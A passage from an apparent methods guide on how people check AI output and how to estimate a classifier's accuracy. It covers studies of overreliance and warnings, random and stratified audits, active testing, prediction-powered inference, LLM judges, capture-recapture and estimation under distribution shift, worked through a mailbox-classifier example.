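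Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded 36 programmers working with an AI coding agent. Each person did six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had a result. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time spent on the repair, so the figures don't show how much extra checking would have helped.

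The programmers were usually sure of their work even when it was wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A recent failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task came right after one where the agent's code had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when they had done a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence, but the students in the ship-identification experiments also reacted strongly to the latest outcome.

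People also respond to the stakes, as they should under the cut-off rule. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when they could earn a larger bonus for doing the task well. They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against its benefit. The study measured checking only indirectly, through how often people relied on wrong answers.

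### What people say about their checking

Surveys and interviews suggest that many people check lightly, and check less once a system has done well. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. The interviewees described looking less closely at the output after repeated success, under time pressure, or when the task didn't matter much.

Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, asked 63 people to try a program that helps write literature reviews and requires the user to approve each stage before it continues. After about 15 minutes of use, participants rated how far they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. Twenty-two chose 4 or 5 out of 5, and another twenty-two chose the midpoint. The participants were predicting their own behavior, and none had finished a full review.

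In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), 527 researchers each described one occasion when they used AI to write code. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person. The actual shares may be higher, since people can leave out steps they took. Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably linked to the checks they described.

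In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people on average rated how often they double-checked AI responses just above the middle of the scale, and 38.9% said high stakes prompted them to check.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers rated how thoroughly they had checked each task, and the researchers compared these ratings with recorded behaviour. Individuals gave themselves higher ratings on tasks where they spent longer or ran the code more often than they usually did. But people who gave themselves higher ratings overall did not spend more time or run the code more often than others. An owner with several reviewers therefore can't find out who checks most carefully by asking them, and should record their checks instead.

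### Warning people about errors

Warnings can make people check more, but they don't reliably improve the results. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly students, to pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard scored the applicants, but it was set up to overrate two unsuitable people and underrate one suitable person for each job. Participants could find these errors only by opening the deeper pages, and the software logged their time, clicks and pages opened.

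One group read that similar systems made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15.2 of the most detailed assessment pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group (0.67 standard deviations). For the second job, they spent 32 seconds on the applicants' interview transcripts, compared with 15 in the control group (0.63 standard deviations). Several other measures of checking did not differ significantly. Another group read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it, and they checked no more than the control group.

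The warned group picked an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five for each job, while the control group averaged 4.10 for one job and 4.46 for the other. Neither difference was significant, but the task was easy, which left little room for a warning to help. Across all participants, people who opened more pages of applicant details chose better, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.49. This may be because careful people open more pages and would choose better anyway.

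*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) measured how often people followed wrong advice. Participants sorted pictures of tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light, while a simulated AI suggested an answer. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, all with the same mix of colours. The table shows the share of these 10 samples that people got wrong. In the second experiment, two groups saw each message, and the table gives their average.

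| Experiment | Message about the AI | Wrong answers where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% |
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% |
| 2 | General warning about errors and bias | 17% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% |
| 3 | General warning about errors and bias | 32% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
| 3 | Warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

In the first experiment, the only significant difference was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. The general warning worked in the second experiment but had no significant effect on the AI-assisted trials in the third, which used nearly the same procedure.

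The effort of checking can't fully explain these mistakes, because people only had to look at a picture that was already on the screen. A wrong belief about the AI's overall accuracy can't fully explain them either. In the first experiment, people who weren't given an accuracy figure followed the AI's wrong advice most often, even though their estimate of its error rate (22%) was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate.

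More specific warnings can lead people to check wrong answers more than right ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people made decisions with help from a language model, and some saw signs of how uncertain its answer was. With uncertainty marked on individual relations in the answer, people made an average of 0.34 web searches when the answer was wrong and 0.16 when it was right. They also clicked links more often when it was wrong (20% compared with 12%). Without any display, or with uncertainty marked on each token, people's checking didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

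### Making checks cheaper

In the search model, making errors easier to find saves time and lets fewer errors through. If the average time to find an error falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time for a draft with a 20% error rate falls from 15.8 minutes to 9.6, and the share of drafts let through with an error halves to 0.42%. A more accurate drafting program would save time without reducing that share. According to Lijo, nobody has yet tested this prediction on people.

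Gegoff and colleagues tested a display that made advice easier to check. Some participants saw charts of how the program had adjusted each vehicle's score for hazards such as storms, so they could see when an adjustment was missing or wrong. The others saw only the final scores. Participants with the charts took 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 18.0 seconds for the others. When the recommended vehicle was the right one, participants with the charts both chose it and correctly judged the program's information 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the others.

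The extra detail did not help people reject wrong recommendations. People using the 90% reliable program rejected 65% of them with the detail and 67% without it. Among people who saw the detail, those using the 65% reliable program rejected more (76%), a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the charts when the program was usually right. The time saved is useful, but someone looking for errors needs to reject more of the wrong recommendations.

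The same problem affects the 7,000 messages in the high band. Suppose the owner can cut a check from a minute to 20 seconds, for example by having the program display the few words that decided the label, and still catch 80% of the errors. The cut-off then falls from 4.2% to 1.4%, and the high band, with a 2% error rate, becomes worth checking. Checking it would take 39 hours and save 56. But it would lose time if the owner caught fewer than 56% of the errors, and the reviewer in the prevalence example caught only 17% in that band. The owner should measure the catch rate with planted errors before starting on the 7,000 messages.

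## Measuring accuracy from a labelled sample

In the running example, the classifier's labels are 54% accurate on the 1,000 messages it is least confident about and 90% accurate on all 10,000. An owner who reviews in order of confidence therefore can't use the accuracy of the reviewed messages as an estimate for the whole mailbox. That accuracy rises to 71% after 3,000 messages and reaches 90% only at the last one.

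*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a review can establish by itself. The 1,000 messages contain 540 correct labels, and nobody has read the other 9,000. The classifier's accuracy is therefore between 5.4%, if all the unread labels are wrong, and 95.4%, if all are right. Reading 3,000 messages narrows the range to between 21.4% and 91.4%. To narrow it further, the owner needs either an assumption about the unread messages, which the next section discusses, or a random sample of them.

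### A random audit

In a random audit, every message has the same chance of selection. The owner draws 300 of the 10,000 messages with a random number generator, checks them all, and takes the share of correct labels as the estimate. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true accuracy:

standard error = √(*a* × (1 − *a*) ÷ *n*)

Here *a* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of messages checked. With an accuracy of 90% and 300 checks, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. About 95% of audits give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so an owner who finds 30 errors can report an accuracy of 90%, with a 95% interval from 86.6% to 93.4%.

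Halving the standard error takes four times as many checks. An interval of one percentage point either way would take about 3,460 checks in a very large mailbox, but about 2,600 in this one, because the sample would then cover a quarter of the messages. When the sample is a small fraction of the mailbox, the size of the mailbox hardly matters, so 300 checks measure accuracy on a million messages almost as well as on 10,000.

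### When the audit finds no errors

If every label in the sample is right, the formula for the standard error gives zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate has no uncertainty. A classifier that is wrong on 2% of the high band would still show no errors in 100 random checks 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰).

If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of *k* correct labels in a row is (1 − *q*)^*k*. The highest error rate that the owner should still consider plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

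upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*) ≈ 3 ÷ *k*

If n checks find no errors, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate at about 3/n. That is 3% after 100 checks. After ten, the rule gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

Lijo uses the rule to work out when a reader may stop checking drafts. In the previous section's example, checking is no longer worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain a serious error. To show with 95% confidence that a drafting program meets that threshold, someone has to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find nothing wrong with any.

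With one error in *k* checks, the limit is about 4.7 ÷ *k*, so reaching 0.85% takes about 560 drafts. But the owner should choose the number of checks beforehand. Suppose the program is wrong in exactly 0.85% of drafts, and the owner plans to stop at 352 if there are no errors but continue to 560 if there is one. The owner would then wrongly pass the program 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Sampling by confidence band

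The classifier's scores can make an audit more precise without introducing the bias of an ordered review. The owner draws a separate random sample from each confidence band, works out the accuracy in each, and weights the results by the size of the bands:

estimated accuracy = Σ (share of all messages in band *j*) × (share of sampled labels in band *j* that are right)

Suppose the owner checks 100 messages from each band and finds 2 errors in the high band, 21 in the middle and 45 in the low. The estimated accuracy is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.79 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 89.9%. Pooling the 300 messages without the weights gives 77%.

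The standard error is

√(Σ *W*ⱼ² × *a*ⱼ × (1 − *a*ⱼ) ÷ *n*ⱼ)

where *W*ⱼ is the band's share of all messages, *a*ⱼ its accuracy and *n*ⱼ the number of checks in it. The table compares ways of spending 300 checks.

| Sample | High band | Middle band | Low band | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from all messages | about 210 | about 60 | about 30 | 1.7 points |
| In proportion to the size of the band | 210 | 60 | 30 | 1.5 points |
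| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.4 points |
| Best allocation | 129 | 105 | 66 | 1.3 points |

A plain random sample may contain too many or too few low-band messages, and fixing the number of checks in each band prevents this. The best allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the number of checks in a band proportional to *W*ⱼ × √(*a*ⱼ(1 − *a*ⱼ)). Large bands get more checks, as do bands where right and wrong labels are evenly mixed. A plain random sample would need 520 checks to be as precise.

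An owner doesn't know the accuracies in advance but can estimate them well enough from a small first sample or from the scores. An owner who has already read the whole low band knows its accuracy exactly and can use all 300 checks on the other two bands, which lowers the standard error to 1.0 point.

The scores need not be calibrated, because they only divide the messages into groups. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.5, a language model that answered 8,000 multiple-choice questions and gave its confidence in each answer. For each way of dividing a sample of 200 answers among the confidence bands, they drew 5,000 samples. The model's true accuracy was 80.54%, and the estimates averaged close to that. The typical error was 2.46 points with proportional samples, 2.41 with the best allocation and 4.56 with equal numbers from each band. A plain random sample of 200 would have a standard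 error of about 2.8 points, so the equal split was much worse than ignoring the scores. Most answers fell into one high-confidence band, and the equal split used most of the checks on bands that were nearly empty. Equal numbers do well in the running example because the largest band there is also the most uniform.

### Finding errors and measuring accuracy in one review

Sampling by band is a special case of a more general method. The owner may give every message a different chance of selection, provided that each chance is known and above zero. An error found on a message with a one-in-ten chance then stands for ten errors, because nine similar messages probably went unread:

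estimated number of errors = Σ 1 ÷ (chance of selection), summed over the errors found

DeepEST, the method from the first section that over-samples likely errors, corrects its accuracy estimates in this way.

One review can therefore do two jobs. The table shows how an owner might spend 1,000 checks, drawn at random within each band.

| Low band | Middle band | High band | Errors found | Standard error of the accuracy estimate |
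|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 460 | no estimate |
| 700 | 200 | 100 | 364 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 200 | 300 | 276 | 0.8 points |
| 220 | 350 | 430 | 180 | 0.7 points |
| at random from all messages | | | 100 | 0.9 points |

The third plan finds nearly three times as many errors as the plain random sample and also measures accuracy slightly better.

The method fails if some messages have no chance of selection. The mixed queue in the section on high-confidence errors had 800 messages from the low band and 200 from the high band. Each low-band error stands for 1.25 errors and each high-band error for 35, so the 368 and 4 errors found lead to an estimate of 600 errors and an accuracy of 94%. This estimate leaves out the 400 errors in the middle band, and weighting can't correct it because no messages from that band could be selected.

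A very small chance of selection causes a milder problem. In the plan with 100 checks in the high band, each error found there adds 70 to the estimated total, or 0.7 points. If the sample contains no errors, the estimate is 140 errors too low, and the calculated standard error leaves out the band. By the rule of three, a sample of 100 with no errors is still consistent with up to about 200 errors among the band's 7,000 messages.

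The same review can include guided searches. A message that the owner is certain to read has a selection chance of 1 and counts once. For example, the owner can read all 200 short messages and draw the random sample from the rest. But if the owner later finds an error by following a hunch, the owner should correct it and leave it out of the estimate.

### Choosing each item with the help of a second model

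Active testing gives each unlabelled item its own chance of being selected for labelling. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) use a second model, the surrogate, to predict the first model's loss on each item. Loss is a penalty for wrong answers, and in most of their experiments it also grows with the first model's confidence in the wrong answer. A program then draws items at random, with higher chances for those with a larger predicted loss. If the surrogate predicted every loss exactly, a single labelled item would give a perfect estimate.

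Each labelled item gets a weight that corrects for the uneven draw:

weight = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1)

Suppose there are *N* items and a budget of *M* labels, and the program picks an item in the *m*th draw with probability *q*. If every remaining item had the same chance of being picked, the item's weight is 1. If the item was three times as likely to be picked as the average one, its weight is about a third.

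On two collections of pictures, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. On a harder collection with 100 classes, it needed about half. These gains depend on the surrogate. With a classifier of clothing pictures trained on only 250 examples, Kossen and colleagues found that choosing items by the classifier's own uncertainty was worse than sampling at random, because its confident mistakes had almost no chance of being selected. A simpler model of a different kind worked better as the surrogate because it made different mistakes. They also gave every item a minimum chance of being selected.

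Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, applied the method to language models that classify text, with a smaller language model as the surrogate. For the same number of labels, the estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling. The method failed in one case, on sentences from film reviews. Of the 45 sentences with the largest losses, 75% had wrong reference labels, and removing such sentences solved the problem. Reviewers' mistakes probably affect an audit with a few large weights more than an unweighted one, since a misjudged item can carry one of those weights.

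The newest results are more modest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that the weighted method did no better than random sampling when models write out their answers instead of choosing a label. The surrogate often rated a question as easy when the larger model got it wrong, and the weights magnified each mismatch. They returned to sampling from groups. A small model answers each question ten times, the program sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ, and the owner checks more questions from large groups with mixed answers. On four sets of questions, this saved between 15% and 28% of the labels, 22.9% on average. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 expert labels chosen this way were as good as 30 for questions chosen at random.

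### Correcting the model's own estimate

In all of these methods the scores decide which messages to read, but only the labels enter the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the predictions in the estimate as well, and a small labelled sample to measure how far off they are. Applied to accuracy, the formula is

estimated accuracy = average confidence over all messages − average of (confidence − outcome) over the audited messages

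where the outcome is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Take the inflated scores from the first section, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 for the three bands. Their average over all 10,000 messages is 97.3%. In a random audit of 300 messages, the confidence will exceed the share of right labels by about 7.3 points, and subtracting that brings the estimate to 90%.

Even badly wrong scores don't bias the accuracy estimate, but the scores reduce the number of labels needed only if they are good. With the calibrated scores of the running example, 300 checks give a standard error of 1.5 points, which would take 383 checks without the scores. With the inflated scores, the standard error is 1.7 points, hardly better than ignoring the scores.

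Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on six scientific questions whose true answers they already knew. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labelled images with the predictions and 449 without them. Across the six questions, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 60%. Treating the predictions as true gave intervals that missed the right answer. The method assumes that the labelled items are a random sample from the same population as the rest, and that the predictor was not trained on them.

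If the predictions are poor, the interval can be wider than one based on the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions a weight between 0 and 1, which the program sets according to their quality. Choi and colleagues note in their survey of this work that the weight itself is uncertain when there are few labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the method to measure search quality. A language model judges many results, and a small set of human judgments corrects its bias. The paper tests this on a public benchmark and on a live comparison of two versions of a product.

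### Language models that label and state their confidence

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, combine prediction-powered inference with uneven sampling. Their method, confidence-driven inference, is for researchers who want a figure about a collection of texts, such as the share of news articles that lean left. It works like this:

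1. A language model labels every text and states its confidence in each label.
2. People label a random selection, with a higher chance for texts where the model is likely to be wrong.
3. As the human labels come in, a program learns how the stated confidence relates to actual mistakes and adjusts the chances.
4. The estimate is the average, over all texts, of the model's label plus a correction. The correction is zero for texts that nobody labelled, and (human label − model's label) ÷ (chance of selection) for the others.

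As before, a weight on the model's labels protects the estimate if they are poor. The owner of the mailbox could use the method to estimate the share of messages that are really about cars. The owner could also estimate the classifier's accuracy, which is the share of messages it labels correctly.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o, an older commercial model, on five questions about politeness, climate headlines and political bias. They needed between about 250 and 750 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 human labels used alone. Intervals based only on the model's labels should have contained the true value 90% of the time, but did so between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the question. The model's labels matched human labels best on the climate headlines, but there they gave an effect in the wrong direction.

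The method requires that the texts come from the population the researcher wants to describe, and this requirement isn't met if the texts change over time. The researcher must also be able to get a human label for any text the program selects. If some texts are too hard to label, the estimate leaves them out and has the same problem as an audit that skips the middle band.

### Estimating from the shape of the scores

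With a stronger assumption, an owner needs very few labels. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (Welinder, Welling and Perona, 2012) assumes that, in a two-class classifier, the scores of each class follow a standard curve, such as a bell curve cut off at zero. The scores of the whole collection are then a mixture of two curves. A program looks for the pairs of curves that fit the unlabelled scores, and a few labels help to determine which curve belongs to which class and how large each class is. The owner can then use the curves to calculate the share of each class above any cut-off.

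For a program that detects pedestrians, ten randomly chosen labels were enough to estimate closely how its errors change with the cut-off. With 20 labels, the method gave better estimates than the labels alone for almost every classifier tested.

The estimate can be biased if the curves don't fit the classifier's scores, as in Welinder and colleagues' example of a classifier of handwritten digits. The assumption that the curves fit was reasonable for most of the paper's data, where one of two standard curves was always among the three best fits. But ten labels are far too few to show that the curves don't fit an unusual classifier, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that risk.

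### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

Every estimate so far takes the reviewer's verdicts as true. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong labels and rejects 1% of the right ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the reviewer will reject 0.8 × 10% + 0.01 × 90%, or 8.9%. The Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct for an imperfect medical test, reverses this calculation:

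true error rate = (observed error rate − *w*) ÷ (*c* − *w*)

Here *c* is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer catches, and *w* is the share of right labels that the reviewer rejects. An observed rate of 8.9% gives (0.089 − 0.01) ÷ 0.79 = 10%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.79 also enlarges the chance error. With 300 checks, the standard error rises from 1.7 to 2.1 points. The owner also has to estimate *c* and *w*, for instance by mixing 100 planted errors and 200 labels known to be right into the audit. Uncertainty in these estimates raises the standard error to about 2.3 points.

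The two rates must be measured under the same conditions as the audit. In the example of the prevalence effect, the reviewer caught only 24 of the 140 errors in the high band and rejected 11 correct labels, which gave an observed error rate of 0.5%. With *c* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.01, the formula gives an impossible error rate of minus 0.6%. With that reviewer's actual rates in the high band, it gives 2%. An owner who audits by band should therefore shuffle the bands together, so that the reviewer applies the same standard to all of them. The planted errors should also be about as hard to notice as real ones.

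### Using a language model as the reviewer

A language model can check many more items than a person can, and the same formula corrects for its errors. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on two sets of questions, which gave 56 pairs of a judge and a model being judged on each set. The formula requires enough human labels to estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. The researchers compared this number of labels with the number a plain random audit would need.

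The judge saved human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on the text questions and in none on the image questions. In the best case, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, a random audit would have needed 1.45 times as many human labels as the method using the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a random audit. When most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly all answers is usually correct, but its verdicts do little to identify the wrong ones. On the image questions, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The formula divides by the difference between these rates, 0.44, which more than doubles any chance error.

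These figures make the judges look better than they are, because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test the judges on. They also compare the judges with a plain random audit instead of the better audit by confidence band.

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct a judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a formula for the uncertainty of the result, which leads to a rule of thumb. If the judge's two kinds of mistake roughly balance and its verdicts cover very many items, the judge saves human labels only if its error rate is below *a* × (1 − *a*), where *a* is the classifier's accuracy. This limit is 9% for a classifier that is 90% accurate, and lower for more accurate classifiers. With the 90% accurate classifier, a judge that is wrong 5% of the time cuts the number of human labels needed by 44%, and one that is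 wrong 12% of the time raises it by a third.

### Estimating the errors that reviewers missed

Two people who check the same messages separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed, without planting any. Suppose they both read 1,000 messages drawn at random from the 10,000. The first finds 80 errors and the second finds 60, and 48 of these are the same. The second reviewer thus found 48 of the first one's 80, or 60%. If the second reviewer finds 60% of all errors, then 60 errors are 60% of the total, and the total is 100:

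estimated total = errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both

The two reviewers together found 92 different errors, so about 8 remain, and the classifier's error rate is about 10% instead of 9.2%. Biologists estimate the number of animals in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next. The standard error of the estimated total is about 4. Only real errors should count, so the reviewers need to settle their disagreements before making the estimate.

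The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first found it. In practice, some errors are harder for everyone to see. Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors are easy, and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other 50 are hard, and each finds 30%. Each reviewer then finds 60 errors, about 45 of which the other also finds. The estimate is 60 × 60 ÷ 45, or 80. The reviewers would conclude that they had missed 5 errors when they had missed 25. Errors that neither can see, such as those in messages about a product neither has heard of, don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

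The estimate is therefore too low when the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. It can be too high if they divide the work, for example if one reads the short messages carefully and the other the long ones, because they will then find few of the same errors.

Two language models make a poor pair for this purpose. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 scientific papers. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The overlap alone doesn't prove a shared blind spot, since two good reviewers would also overlap if they found the same real faults. But the scientists' comments also revealed 16 recurring weaknesses that the AI reviewers had and the human reviewers did not, such as losing track of material spread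 over several files. A person and a model are likely to be more independent, since about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made.

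## Estimating accuracy without new labels

An audit measures accuracy on the messages the owner sampled from. The classifier may do better or worse on next month's messages, because people write about new subjects or in different ways. A difference between the data used to validate a model and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift. The owner could run a new audit every month, but each one takes a few hundred checks.

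Several methods try to estimate the classifier's accuracy on new messages from its scores on them and the labels on old messages. Each assumes that something has stayed the same. In the examples below, the owner knows the accuracy in each confidence band for the 10,000 old messages and has no labels for 10,000 new ones.

### Average confidence

The simplest method is to average the classifier's confidence over the new messages and use the result as the accuracy estimate. The average equals the accuracy if the scores are perfectly calibrated, as *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) explains.

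The scores have to be calibrated on the new messages, but the owner can check calibration only on the old ones, and it often doesn't carry over. Guillory and colleagues found that image classifiers' average confidence on new kinds of picture was usually too high. The same condition applies if the owner averages the scores separately for each predicted topic. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) states that, for classifiers that label content safe or unsafe, the average score for one verdict estimates how often that verdict is right only if the scores are calibrated to current traffic.

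### Difference of confidences

Guillory and colleagues propose using only the change in average confidence:

estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

Subtracting the drop in average confidence from the accuracy on old data corrects for scores that are too high by the same amount on old and new data. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 90% and an average confidence of 97% on the old messages. If its average confidence falls to 95% on the new ones, its estimated accuracy is 88%.

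An owner who has labels from several earlier shifts can also use them to learn how much accuracy usually falls for each point that confidence drops. With this refinement, the method's errors in estimating accuracy on new kinds of picture were 46% smaller than those of the other methods Guillory and colleagues tried.

### Thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count low scores instead of averaging all the scores. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has four steps:

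1. Measure the classifier's error rate on old, labelled messages.
2. Find the cut-off that puts the same share of those messages below it.
3. Score the new messages with the same classifier.
4. Take the share of new messages below the cut-off as the new error rate.

In the running example, the old error rate is 10% and the low band holds 10% of the messages, so the cut-off is at the top of the low band. The method counts every label below the cut-off as wrong and every label above it as right. On the old messages, it counts 540 correct labels in the low band as wrong and 540 wrong labels in the other two bands as right, so its mistakes cancel. The estimate is right on the new messages if the mistakes still cancel there.

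The cut-off depends only on the order of the scores, so inflating them all in the same way doesn't change the accuracy estimate. Garg and colleagues tried both the highest class probability and the entropy as the score, and entropy usually worked slightly better.

### Reweighting old labels

Importance weighting uses the old labels again but gives more weight to the kinds of message that have become more common:

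weight = share of the new messages ÷ share of the old messages

The owner can define the kinds of message by confidence band, length or any other feature visible without a label. The method assumes that accuracy within each kind hasn't changed. It also needs old examples of every kind, because it has no basis for estimating accuracy on messages unlike any in the old set.

### A shift that the scores reveal

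Suppose the new messages are harder. The high band now holds 65% of them, the middle band 17% and the low band 18%, while accuracy within each band stays at 98%, 80% and 54%. The true accuracy is 0.65 × 0.98 + 0.17 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.54, or 87.0%.

The owner reweights the old labels by multiplying each band's errors by its weight. The weights are 0.65/0.70, 0.17/0.20 and 0.18/0.10, so the 140, 400 and 460 errors become 130, 340 and 828. The total is 1,298 errors in 10,000, or an accuracy of 87.0%.

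The table compares the four methods, first with the calibrated scores and then with the inflated scores from the first section (0.99, 0.95 and 0.90).

| Method | Calibrated scores | Inflated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 87.0% | 96.7% |
| Difference of confidences | 87.0% | 89.4% |
| Thresholded confidence | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Old labels reweighted by band | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| True accuracy | 87.0% | 87.0% |

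Thresholded confidence gives an estimate five points too low because it counts all 800 extra messages in the low band as errors, although 54% of the labels in that band are right. Average confidence is exact with calibrated scores and nearly ten points too high with inflated ones. The difference of confidences corrects most of the inflation, but the inflated scores also span a narrower range, so they understate the fall in accuracy.

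Reweighting gives the best estimate here because the example satisfies its assumption exactly. Real shifts usually don't, and thresholded confidence has done better in experiments. Garg and colleagues calibrated every classifier on its old data, then measured how far each method's estimate was from the true accuracy, in percentage points.

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Reweighting by score | Thresholded confidence |
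|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of objects from new collections | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Living things of kinds missing from the training data | 26.1 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 11.4 |

The method possibly works because classifiers often become overconfident on new data, so exaggerating the effect of low scores may bring the estimate closer to the truth. Garg and colleagues also prove that the method is exact in one simple setting, where a classifier relies partly on a real cue and partly on a coincidental one, as when a program that tells cats from dogs also uses fur colour. The old cut-off stays correct if only the coincidence becomes more or less common, but the method overestimates accuracy if the real cue also becomes fainter.

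The last row of the table shows that estimates can be far off when a classifier has learned a broad category from some of its members and is then tested on others. On the four sets of pictures that Garg and colleagues built this way, the average error of thresholded confidence ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. When they fitted the difference of confidences to shifts among familiar kinds of picture and applied it to unfamiliar kinds, its error fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points. This was still higher than the 10.2 points for thresholded confidence, which needed no fitting.

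### A shift that the scores hide

Now suppose the shares of the three bands stay at 70%, 20% and 10%, but accuracy in the high band falls from 98% to 90%. This could happen if people started writing about electric cars in words that the classifier associates with computers. The high band would contain 700 errors instead of 140, and the true accuracy would be 84.4%.

The scores look the same as before. Average confidence is still 90%, and 10% of the messages are still below the cut-off, so both methods estimate 90% accuracy. The difference of confidences is zero, and the weights are all 1, so the other two methods also give 90%.

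An owner who reviews in order of confidence would not notice the change either, because the low and middle bands contain as many errors as usual. Random checks in the high band would reveal it, since 100 of them should turn up about 10 errors instead of 2. If accuracy were still 98%, fewer than one in 10,000 such audits would find 10 or more errors.

The owner can turn this into a rule, such as investigating whenever 100 checks of the high band find five or more errors. If accuracy were still 98%, this rule would lead to a needless investigation in 5% of audits. If accuracy had fallen to 90%, it would lead to an investigation in 98% of audits, but if accuracy had fallen only to 96%, it would do so in just 37%.

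Reweighting can detect some hidden shifts if the owner weights by something besides the score. In the section on high-confidence errors, the high band contained 200 short messages, 30% of them misfiled, and 6,800 others with 80 errors. Suppose the band stays the same size but now includes 1,000 short messages. At the same error rates, it would contain about 371 errors, and overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 87.7%. Reweighting by band would still give 90%, because the bands are as large as before. Reweighting by band and length would give 87.7%, but only if the owner already suspects that length matters and has checked enough short messages.

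### Agreement between models

Two classifiers can sometimes reveal each other's accuracy. Suppose each sorts messages into two classes, each is wrong with probability *e*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

share of agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

If they agree on 82% of the messages, the equation gives *e* = 10%, since 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. It also gives *e* = 90%, because two classifiers that are each wrong 90% of the time would agree just as often. To rule out that solution, the owner has to assume that they are better than chance.

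With three classifiers, the error rates can differ. Write *a*₁₂ for the share of messages on which the first and second agree. Independence then gives 2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂), and likewise for the other pairs, so the first classifier's error rate follows from

(1 − 2*e*₁)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2*a*₂₃ − 1)

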